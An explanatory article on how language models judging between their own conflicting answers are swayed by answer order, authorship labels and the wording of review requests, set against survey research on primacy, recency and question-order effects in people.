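# Order and recency effects when language models judge between their own conflicting answers

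## What does it mean for a model to judge between its own answers, and how is bias measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Many systems have the model itself decide which answer to keep, either by asking it to check its work or by showing it several of its own attempts and having it pick one. This decision is an *adjudication*. It should depend on the merits of the answers, but it may instead depend on their order, the labels saying who wrote them, or the phrasing of the request. A *recency effect* is a preference for what came last that its content does not justify, and a *primacy effect* is the same kind of preference for what came first. Survey researchers documented both in people long before language models existed. In models, these effects matter most when nobody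 reads both answers, because the adjudication alone then determines what the user or the next program receives.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer can turn a right answer into a wrong one, or a wrong answer into a right one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023. Both use the same *review request*, a prompt that asks a model to reconsider: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In the first example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts are on sale at four for 5 dollars, and the model must work out how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first calculated a daily cost of 2.50 dollars and a total of 75 dollars, which is correct. After the review request, it multiplied the daily cost by 15 instead of 30 and answered 37.50 dollars. In the second,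 Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and needs three quarters of a gift bag per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost 2 dollars each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the no-shows twice and answered 18 dollars. After the review request, it subtracted them only once and got the correct total of 24 dollars.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because of chance or because its input has changed. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. Above zero, the software picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ at a single word and end with different numbers. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which removes nearly all the chance.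 Asking the model to review its answer can still change it, because the request adds text to the input and the probabilities depend on the whole input. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo at temperature 0, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems still fell from 91.5% to 88% after one round of review. Their explanation is that a well-designed first prompt already draws out about the best answer the model can give. The review request adds no new information about the problem, but it can move the model away from that answer.

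### Three ways to settle a disagreement

*Self-correction* means asking a model to review its own answer and decide whether to replace it, without new outside information. Huang and colleagues used three calls for this: the model answers, criticises its answer, then answers again with the criticism in view. Others use a shorter form, and the details can determine the result. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, under several protocols. In one of them, the model returns the verdict KEEP or CHANGE. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems correctly both before and after this review, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This stability came partly from the software, which filled in KEEP by default in 432 cases, while the model itself returned KEEP in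 869.

The alternative is to show a model several candidate answers together and have it choose. A model in this role is a *selector*. The candidates may be its own or come from elsewhere, and this distinction matters here because many experiments on selectors use other systems' texts. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), for example, the small model Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 arithmetic problems, and a different model, Qwen 2.5, picked between them. The picked answers were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the first candidates.

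In *self-consistency*, no judge is needed, because the experimenter samples several independent answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. A single answer was right in 76.7% of cases. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and self-consistency reached 88.2%. They regarded the debate as a vote too, with the model doing the tallying, which on these 2023 figures was less accurate than simple counting.

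### Harm, recovery and the break-even point

To tell whether adjudication helps, we have to track how it changes individual answers. Let *p* be the share of questions the model initially answers correctly. The *harm rate*, *h*, is the share of those correct answers that become wrong after adjudication. The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

Suppose there are *N* questions. At the start *pN* answers are correct, and the review spoils *hpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and the review repairs *r*(1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing by *N* and subtracting the losses from the gains gives

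change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

This is bookkeeping. It holds for any set of questions on which someone has scored both answers by the same rule, and it assumes nothing about how the model works. The review raises accuracy when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when

*r* > *h* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Reviewing a good model is much harder than reviewing a poor one because the multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) rises with initial accuracy. Reitich points out that it is 3 when the model starts at 75% correct and 19 when it starts at 95%. Suppose a model answers 1,900 of 2,000 questions correctly, and the review spoils 3% of those correct answers, or 57. To break even, the review must repair 57 of the 100 wrong answers, so a 3% harm rate requires a 57% recovery rate. If the harm rate exceeds one in nineteen, about 5.3%, even repairing every error would not make up the loss.

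Several groups have arrived at these quantities separately and given them different names. Zhang uses harm and recovery, Reitich uses corruption and correction, and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses harmful and beneficial revision rates. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng treat repeated review as a feedback loop and independently reach the same break-even condition, which they offer as a rule for when to keep iterating.

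Zhang's counts illustrate the condition for models that reviewed their own answers. The arithmetic questions come from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and the reading questions come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The break-even column is calculated from the counts.

| Model and task | Correct at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Recovery rate needed | Change in points |
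|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because few of its answers were correct to begin with. The larger one changed about one in twenty of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell. The smaller model was much more likely to spoil a correct answer, but it would look like the better reviewer of its own work if we compared only changes in accuracy.

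Strong models may also gain little because they make fewer but "deeper" errors, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes. In its sample, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation slips, which are easy to catch on a second look, compared with 22% for a DeepSeek model, whose mistakes were more often in how it set up the problem. If that holds generally, *r* falls as models get stronger, while the *r* needed to break even rises. The evidence is thin, though, and Zhang's arithmetic results do not fit it well, because the 14B model was far more accurate than the small Llama and also recovered a larger share of its errors.

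Published studies often report only accuracy before and after self-correction, which leaves open how many wrong answers the model fixed and how many correct ones it spoiled. In the best-known result in the field, Huang and colleagues gave 200 arithmetic problems to the August 2023 version of GPT-4. It answered 191 correctly at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich worked out from these totals that the review must have harmed eight more answers than it recovered. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, it recovered between 0 and 9 and harmed between 8 and 17. The harm rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, is therefore between 4% and 9%, but the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that became correct, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

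In a more informative variant of the experiment, the researchers checked GPT-4's answers against the correct ones and let it revise only those it had gotten wrong. The number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. Since GPT-4 couldn't change any correct answers, it must have fixed exactly four errors. So it could fix some of its mistakes when someone else decided which answers to revise.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models do better on balance, though not uniformly. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, asked thirteen recent models to choose the best of four designs for a computing system using evidence from a simulator with a planted flaw, and then to review their choice. Each model attempted 58 problems three times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the review corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, raising accuracy by 12 points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected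 17 and introduced 15, so accuracy rose by only one point even though the review changed whether 32 choices were correct.

Reitich warns against applying such rates from one setting to another, because they describe the whole combination of model, task, request and input. Reordering a fixed set of candidates is enough to shift them.

### When a preference for the later answer is reasonable

A model can have good reason to favor its second answer, so not every switch to it is a recency effect. In the SIRIS experiment, exactly one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two choices was right in 41 attempts, and the later choice was right in 31 of them. A judge that knew only the order of the choices would do well to pick the later one. For Terra, the same policy would have been right in 17 of 32 attempts, which is about chance. In general, the later answer is more likely to be right exactly when the review meets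 the break-even condition.

A second attempt has advantages because the model has already spent computation on the problem and has a draft to work from. It may also have looked at more evidence. SIRIS let models open files during the review that they had skipped at first, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator code that contained the flaw in 80% of conversations but in only 4% of first turns. Hwang and colleagues therefore interpret their counts cautiously, since the changes mix reconsideration with extra computation, newly read files and doubt caused by the request itself. They did not run an independent second attempt or a continuation with the same amount of computation, either of which would have separated these effects.

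The 31 good switches therefore have two possible explanations. Sol may have compared its two answers and usually kept the better one, or it may have favoured its latest answer regardless of content, and the latest answer happened to be better informed. A user would notice the difference only on problems where the second attempt has no advantage, or where the review request is worded to provoke a change. To tell the two explanations apart, a test has to hold the content of the answers fixed and vary something else.

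### Four influences on one decision

Four things can vary: the quality of the answers, their order, their visible authorship, and the wording of the request. A simple model treats them as separate pushes that add up. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of an event, on which scale 0 is an even chance, +1 is 73% and −1 is 27%. Then

log-odds of choosing the second answer = *q* + *o* + *a* + *w*,

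where

- *q* is how much better the second answer looks on its content, and is negative if the first looks better;
- *o* is the pull of coming later, negative for a model that favours what came first;
- *a* is the effect of any sign of who wrote which answer;
- *w* is the push that the request gives towards changing or keeping.

Suppose the first answer is somewhat better, with *q* = −1. A judge free of other influences would choose the second answer 27% of the time. A recency effect of 0.6 raises this to 40%, and a request that hints at a mistake, with *w* = 1, raises it further to 65%, so the judge now usually chooses the worse answer. If the first answer is far better, with *q* = −4, the same two effects raise the chance of a wrong choice only from 2% to 8%. Moderate biases change the outcome when the answers are close in quality but seldom when one is clearly better, so a test made up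 of easy cases will miss them.

Bradley and Terry proposed this form in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, and Davidson and Beaver added an order term in 1977. *DIAL* (2026) applies that version to language models and fits a separate order term to each judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for a judge's affinity for the model behind each answer. This includes *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Neither formula has a term for wording, so *w* extends them to cases where the request varies.

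When both answers are the judge's own, the affinity terms are equal and cancel, so a liking for its own style gives the model no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Its choice can still depend on whether an answer appears in the conversation as its own earlier turn or as if from a user. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models of that year, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to pick out their own answer from two, three or five without such signs of its source, and found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best, and the weaker ones regularly chose a stronger model's answer over their own. Newer models may be better at recognizing their own answers, so an experimenter who wants *a* to be zero should test for this.

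### How to isolate each influence

Order is the easiest influence to isolate, so long as both answers stand on one page. In a *swap test* the experimenter runs the comparison twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. A preference for an answer moves with the answer. A *position bias*, which is a selector's tendency to favour a place in the list whatever answer stands there, stays with the place. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reduces this to a little algebra. Score the verdict +2 if the answer in place A is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the advantage lies with place B. Write *q* for the preference for the answer that starts in place A, and *b* for the preference for place A itself. Then

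verdict in the original order = *q* + *b*,

verdict in the reversed order = −*q* + *b*.

Half the difference between the two verdicts is *q*, and half their sum is *b*. A judge that says "A is slightly better" both times scores +1 and +1, which gives *q* = 0 and *b* = 1: the whole verdict came from the place. A judge that scores +2 and then 0 has *q* = 1 and *b* = 1. It does prefer the answer, and the place adds as much again. (Averaging over both orders, a common remedy, relies on the same cancellation.)

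Adding the terms is an approximation. *The Format is the Filter* found *b* = −0.33 for both a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge, a third of a step in favour of the later place. But when both places held the same text, these judges declared a tie in 96% and nearly 100% of trials, and a constant pull towards place B should have affected those trials too. The measured *b* is best read as an average over the comparisons in the test, and the bias may be much larger on some pairs than on others.

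Judges also differ in which position they favour and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the non-tied verdicts that did not follow the text when two summaries swapped places. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such verdicts; in 794 it chose the later summary both times, and in one it chose the earlier summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the later position and 38 for the earlier. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which compared replies from different models, three judges instead favoured the first reply, picking it 61 to 66% of the time. An order term of about 0.6 would produce a split of that size between evenly matched answers. These experiments show that the measurement works and that the bias varies, but because the judges compared texts by other systems, they do not show how the same judges treat two of their own answers.

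Leaving out the order term can make a judge seem much less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) takes a judge whose sensitivity to quality is 1 and gives it a position effect of 4. A statistical fit that ignores position then estimates the judge's sensitivity at only 0.08, because its verdicts so often follow position instead of quality.

The swap test is limited too, because it separates the effect of position from the effect of the answer as a whole, not from the effect of quality alone. Length and a confident tone move with the answer, as does a label naming the author if the experimenter moves it with the text. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves more generally that comparisons between answers identify the position term and the *apparent* quality of each answer, but that no number of comparisons can separate apparent quality into real quality and a bias for some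 feature of the text. That requires outside information, such as an answer key.

To isolate the effect of answer quality, the experimenter hides the first answer, asks the question again with as much computation as a review would have used, and scores the new answer against the answer key. With the first answer hidden, neither order nor authorship can affect the score, so it shows how accurate a second attempt is. If reviewed answers score lower than these fresh ones, then the presence of the first answer, or the request to review it, lowered the score.

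Changing only the labelled source of a claim can, in principle, isolate the effect of authorship on a model's judgment. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they gave the same audit instruction but repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B openly rejected a wrong arithmetic claim in none of 30 trials when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 87% of trials when the claim was repeated as a memory entry. Chen and colleagues conclude that the label accounts for much of the models' apparent inability to catch their own errors.

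Their design changes more than the label, though. The relabelled claim is a second copy placed nearer the end of the prompt, and the baseline has no such copy, so the label's effect can't be separated from the effects of repetition and recency. A further test on Qwen2.5-72B partly supports this concern, since wrapping the copy in plain brackets or tags with no role attached produced some of the increase, and the role label added the rest. The score also counts only open rejections, but models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. Finally, the claim is planted, so it is not strictly the model's own.

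Rephrasing the review request isolates the effect of its wording, provided that the first answers stay fixed. Zhang tested five review requests on eleven models with the reading questions, using the same first answers for every request. Any difference in outcome therefore comes from the request or from chance in the second reply. All five requests lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral one lowered it least.

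### Order on a page and order in time

The answers in a conversation are harder to reverse than the items in a list. In the yogurt example, the second answer opens with an apology for "the error in my previous response", which makes no sense if that answer comes first. Even a second answer without such a reference depends on the first, because the model wrote it with the first answer in its input. The review request also has to stay between the two answers.

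A swap test can measure the order term in the additive model because the term changes sign between runs. In a live review, the second answer is always the later one, the first is always marked as coming from an earlier turn, and the request has always just invited a change. The terms *o*, *a* and *w* therefore never vary independently, so the data yield only their sum, combined with the average difference in quality.

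Experimenters can partly solve the problem of reversing the order of answers in a conversation by collecting two answers independently and writing either one into the transcript as the earlier turn. However, the resulting conversation never took place, and a model may treat a turn written for it differently from one it produced. A swap test, which presents both answers together and then reverses their order, is easier to run and has fewer confounds, but a model that passes it may still abandon its earlier answer when the same two answers come in sequence with a question in between.

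## What do surveys show about order and wording effects in people, and do models follow the same pattern?

In surveys, too, order on a page tends to have a different effect from order in time. People who read the possible answers on a card tend to favour the top of the list, while people who hear an interviewer read the same answers aloud tend to favour the end. Researchers detect this with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which they give comparable groups of respondents different versions of the question. It resembles a swap test, except that each person answers only one version, so researchers learn how much order shifts a population's answers but not which individuals' answers it changed.

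### Reading a list and hearing one

The standard demonstration with a printed list comes from the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. 905 people saw the list in the usual order, and 446 others saw it reversed. The table gives five of the qualities.

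| Quality | Place, usual order | Chosen | Place, reversed order | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Honesty's share fell 17 points when it moved down the card, but it was still the most popular choice. Good manners dropped from fifth place to eleventh. This fits the previous section's additive model, where the order term is half the difference in log-odds between the two orders, about 0.6 for manners and 0.4 for honesty.

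Assignment to groups was not fully random, and the people who saw the usual order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. They also found almost no order effect when interviewers then asked which three qualities were the *least* important. By then people knew the list, and three of its items were already ruled out.

Krosnick and Alwin explain the order effect as *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. On their account, people come to the first items on a card with a clear head and mostly think of reasons to choose them. Later items get less attention, and someone who has already found three acceptable qualities has little reason to read on. If this is right, order should matter most to people who find the comparison hard. Krosnick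 and Alwin split the sample by schooling and vocabulary score. All six qualities at the ends of the list showed a significant order effect in the group with less schooling and lower scores, compared with only one of the six in the other group, though differences in sample size account for part of that contrast.

When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the same theory predicts recency, because the second option interrupts any thought about the first and only the last is followed by a pause. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys run between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 respondents each. Each question offered two options, and an option gained an average of 2.19 percentage points when it came last. Recency was statistically significant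 in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in 1.8%, which is no more than chance would produce. The other 79% showed no significant effect.

The average effect is therefore small. Between two evenly matched options, a gain of 2.19 points corresponds to an order term of about 0.04, compared with about 0.6 for the three language-model judges described earlier. But the effect varied considerably. People with at least some college education shifted by 0.6 points, and people who had not finished high school by 2.9. Questions that were hard to understand produced larger shifts, mostly among less educated people. Shifts were also larger late in an interview, growing by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, although this relation did not appear in the experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

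Question wording also changed the size of the order effect. A listener who hears "Which of the following do you think describes him, trustworthy or dangerous?" knows to wait for the options. "How do you feel about him? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after its first sentence, so a listener may form an opinion before hearing any options and then accept the first one that fits. Holbrook and colleagues found that the recency effect was about 1.5 points smaller for questions of the second type. They also timed interviewers in a set of recordings and found slightly longer pauses after such an opening sentence (0.38 seconds) than between two options (0.32 seconds), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So the additive model's wording term *w* and order term *o* are not always separate, because wording can change when a person starts to judge and therefore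 how much order matters.

Miller and Krosnick (1998) examined 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections and found reliable effects of ballot name order in 48% of them. The advantage averaged 2.5% and nearly always went to the candidate listed first. It was larger where the ballot did not show party affiliation, where the race had received little publicity and where no incumbent was running, all of which leave voters with less information. Miller and Krosnick also expected the effect to reverse, favoring candidates listed later, when voters can think only of reasons to vote against the candidates.

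The contrast between cards and speech has many exceptions. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed older experiments on spoken options and found some in which the last option gained, several with a negligible effect, and a set of four simple questions in which the first option gained about 2%. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, still described the field as full of apparently inconsistent findings. The Gallup data established the average direction for two-option questions on the telephone, but pollsters cannot use them to predict what will happen with a particular question.

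### Earlier questions, agreement and the options on offer

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when the list of options stays fixed. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) takes the results from a 2002 review by David Moore. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but 3 points when comparing answers to the second. Moore called this a consistency effect because people's second answer moved towards their first.

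Wang and Busemeyer propose that answering a question changes the belief behind it. Their model uses probability rules from quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can matter. It represents a person's belief as an arrow of length 1, and each question as a pair of axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The probability of a yes is the square of the arrow's projection on the yes axis. Answering moves the arrow onto the axis of the answer given, and the next question starts from there. In their illustration, the chance of a yes is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each is asked about first. The two yes axes are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer about one man, the chance of a yes about the other is cos²(45°), or 50%. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each is asked about second. The gap also narrowed in the poll, though the numbers were different.

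A later answer can also move away from an earlier one. Kalton and Schuman describe a survey in which 34% of people asked first about general driving standards said they had fallen, compared with 27% of people asked first about young drivers. People who had just answered about young drivers may have taken the general question to be about everyone else. Answers to the question about young drivers did not depend on the order. Many other experiments on question order have found no effect. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order made no detectable difference.

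The best-known wording effect is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, which Kalton and Schuman report, one group read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group read the reverse. If wording had no effect, the share who agreed with the first statement should match the share who disagreed with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Asking a judge "Is your answer wrong?" instead of "Is your answer right?" reverses the wording in the same way, and a judge that tends to say yes would come to opposite conclusions.

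The answer options in a question also affect how people respond. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of people gave an opinion. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, the figure fell to 10% or less. Asking a model to find problems with its answer, without saying there may be none, leaves out a similar option.

An experiment on family income suggests that such effects persist even when a question has a factual answer, as most of the problems in self-correction experiments do. In one version, telephone interviewers asked whether income was more than $5,000, then $7,500 and so on upward, and stopped at the first no. In the other, they started at $25,000 and worked downward, stopping at the first yes. Kalton and Schuman report that 37.5% of families gave an income of $15,000 or more in the upward version, compared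 with 63.7% in the downward one. People in both versions tended to give the answer that ended the sequence early. The 26-point difference is larger than any in the table of children's qualities, even though people could in principle have looked up their income.

### Asking people about their own earlier answers

In these experiments, people choose between options that someone else wrote. A *reconciled reinterview* is closer to a model judging between its own conflicting answers. An interviewer repeats a question that the person answered earlier and, if the answers differ, asks which is correct. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, has used such reinterviews to check its data. *On the quality of reinterview data* (Biemer and Forsman, 1992) describes a design with two separate subsamples. In one, interviewers reconcile discrepancies to get more accurate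 answers. In the other, they conduct the second interview independently of the first to measure how much answers vary by chance.

The design matters because an interviewer who can see the original answer may steer the respondent back to it, or simply copy it. Suppose two independent interviews would disagree in 10% of cases, but three out of ten reinterviews carry over the original answer without asking again. The recorded disagreement then falls to 7%, making the original data look better than they are. An independent subsample helps detect this effect, because if access to the first answer has no influence, disagreement before reconciliation should be about equally common in both groups. The subsample serves the same purpose as the fresh attempt with the first answer hidden, which the previous section recommended for models. Even with better interviewing, reconciliation examines only discrepancies,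 so it misses cases where someone gives the same wrong answer twice.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people every year or so, can deliberately remind them of their earlier answers. In *dependent interviewing*, a practice that Annette Jäckle and other survey methodologists have studied, the interviewer says something like "Last time you told us you worked as an electrician. Is that still the case?" Survey organisations do this because asking without a reminder produces too many false changes, as when someone describes the same job in different words and seems to have switched occupations. But the reminder may also hide real changes, because "yes" is both the agreeable answer (acquiescence) and the one that takes least effort (satisficing). Some surveys therefore ask the question afresh and mention the earlier answer only if the new one conflicts with it. This is close to showing a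 model two of its own independent answers, whereas giving the reminder first is more like asking a model to review its earlier answer.

People asked the same question twice may repeat their answer simply because they remember it. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, an immediate repeat always gives the same answer, because the arrow already lies on that answer's axis. A different question in between can turn the arrow and make the repeated answer uncertain. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this on 325 people with 12 sets of issues and found support for it, contrary to an earlier report. So a person's answer can become unstable without any new information about the issue or any hint that the answer was wrong.

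Pollsters also challenge answers directly. In a March 2017 survey for the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health-policy organisation, people first said whether they supported a requirement that all private health plans cover maternity care. Supporters then heard that some people would have to pay for benefits they do not use, and opponents heard that without the rule maternity cover could become unaffordable for people who need it. After this, 28% of supporters and 43% of opponents abandoned their position by changing sides, moving to "don't know" or refusing to answer. An opinion on health insurance can't be marked correct or incorrect, so these figures are not harm and recovery rates. The follow-up also gave people an argument, which "Are you sure?" does not, so switching may have been reasonable.

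### Judging after each item or once at the end

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered an account of why the same evidence sometimes produces primacy and sometimes recency. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person starts from a current belief, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it in the light of new evidence. Write *B* for the belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* for the strength of an item. In a simplified version,

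belief after a supporting item = *B* + *s*(1 − *B*),

belief after an opposing item = *B* − *sB*.

Supporting evidence raises a person's belief in a claim by a fraction of the gap between that belief and certainty, while opposing evidence lowers it by a fraction of its current strength. So the more strongly someone believes a claim, the more an objection lowers that belief.

For example, a person might start with a belief of 0.5 and see one supporting and one opposing item, each of strength 0.5. If the supporting item comes first, belief rises to 0.75, and the opposing item then halves it to 0.375. If the opposing item comes first, belief falls to 0.25, and the supporting item then closes half of the 0.75 gap to 1, giving 0.625. The same evidence therefore leaves belief on the side of whichever item came last. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence,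 would add up independent items on the log-odds scale, so two opposite items of equal weight would cancel and belief would return to 0.5 in either order.

This recency effect depends on the person updating after every item. Someone who gives a single judgement at the end may instead combine the evidence first and adjust once. If, for illustration, the first item gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, the net evidence in our example is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 when the supporting item comes first. Belief then moves from 0.5 to 0.55, or to 0.45 in the reverse order. The first item now has more influence, but the difference between the two orders is smaller than with step-by-step updating. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency for short series of mixed evidence when people judge step by step, and primacy for short, simple series when they judge once at the end. With complicated items,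 they expected people to update step by step even when asked for a judgement only at the end, which would again produce recency.

If a model anchors and adjusts as people do, the theory predicts recency when the model gives an answer, reconsiders and answers again, because it is judging step by step. The theory predicts primacy when the model sees two short answers side by side and gives one verdict at the end. With two long derivations, the effect might shift back towards recency. However, experiments on models give some reason to doubt that they anchor and adjust as people do.

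### How far models resemble people

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023), the first systematic comparison on survey questions, found that models generally did not shift their answers as people do. It tested nine models of the time with changes known to affect people, such as reversing the options or inviting agreement. The models also reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people, such as misspellings. The comparison covered the direction of each shift but not its size, and the questions were in English and mostly about American matters.

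Those models are now several generations old, but a recent comparison points to the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on single arguments from real discussions, with human labels recording whether each argument had changed someone's belief. All eight reached only slight agreement with those labels. Some were too resistant to arguments and others too receptive. How far a model departed from people depended on how the argument was written and which persuasive strategy it used, but not on the type of claim.

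Several 2026 experiments found primacy effects, in which models gave more weight to evidence they saw earlier. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced sets of documents for and against a claim and reversed the order. Models stayed closer to their prior belief when the supporting documents came first. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge guilt in a simulated trial, and they discounted weak later evidence that contradicted a stronger early signal. Both large and small models departed from Bayes' rule, even when prompted to follow it. The researchers supplied the evidence in both experiments, so neither shows how a model would judge between two of its own answers.

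*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gives a better idea of the effect's size. It tested Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, on 13 items under ten conditions that varied the heading and text of the prompt. The model consistently favored the first option, but the strength of the effect varied. With a neutral heading and no added cues, the order effect was 0.88 in log-odds, which would give the first of two evenly matched options 71% of choices. With a framed heading and one cue, it was 0.17, which would give the first option 54%. The order terms of 0.4 and 0.6 for children's qualities fall within this range, though picking three items from thirteen on a card is a different task. The results resemble the Gallup experiments more closely, because in both the wording of the question changed how much order mattered.

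Other results don't fit a general rule of primacy. In the experiment described in the previous section, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the later of two summaries. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which had models choose among options supplied by the researchers, found that they leaned towards the first option when all were strong and towards later ones when they were weaker. It also found a preference for the middle option that earlier research had not reported in people or models. The shift with quality may have a human parallel. Miller and Krosnick expected the same shift towards later options among voters who could think only of reasons against the candidates, and weak options are more likely to prompt such reasons. It is not known whether anything similar happens inside the models.

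The most direct test of the belief-adjustment idea varies when the experimenter asks for a judgement. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) starts from the finding that people's order effects depend on whether they update their beliefs during the evidence or only at the end. It tests language models for the same dependence and reports that many differ from people, with timing producing opposite biases. If this also holds for a model's own answers, the predictions drawn above from Hogarth and Einhorn would fail in both settings, and researchers could not use the human literature to predict which answer a model will favour. However, the experiment used evidence, and a model may behave differently after giving an answer than after only reading evidence.

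Cekinmez and colleagues also report that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors, but this is not true of every kind of task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's performance hardly varied with position, even without step-by-step reasoning. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, showed more bias, which switching on its reasoning mode reduced. A Qwen3 model performed almost uniformly across positions in English but fluctuated noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a model can find the right answer wherever it appears and still report a belief that depends on the order of the evidence. However, they rule out a single trend for newer models, so anyone who relies on a particular model has to test it on the task in question.

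*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives a clean way to run such a test. The experimenters placed the same short piece of evidence at one of four positions among ten, filled the other nine with identical neutral text, and asked for a probability each time. A model unaffected by order would give the same probability for all four positions. Position had the largest effect on a classifier, the only system in the comparison that did not state its probability in words.

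### Memory, fatigue and the way a model reads

Explanations of order effects in people rely on limits that have no obvious counterpart in a language model. People surveyed by telephone must hold the options in short-term memory, where the last one is freshest. They can think about each option only until the interviewer starts the next, and by the sixtieth question they are tired. A model receives the whole prompt as text and can draw on all of it at every step. It doesn't need a pause to consider each option and doesn't get tired, although a long conversation gives it more text to handle.

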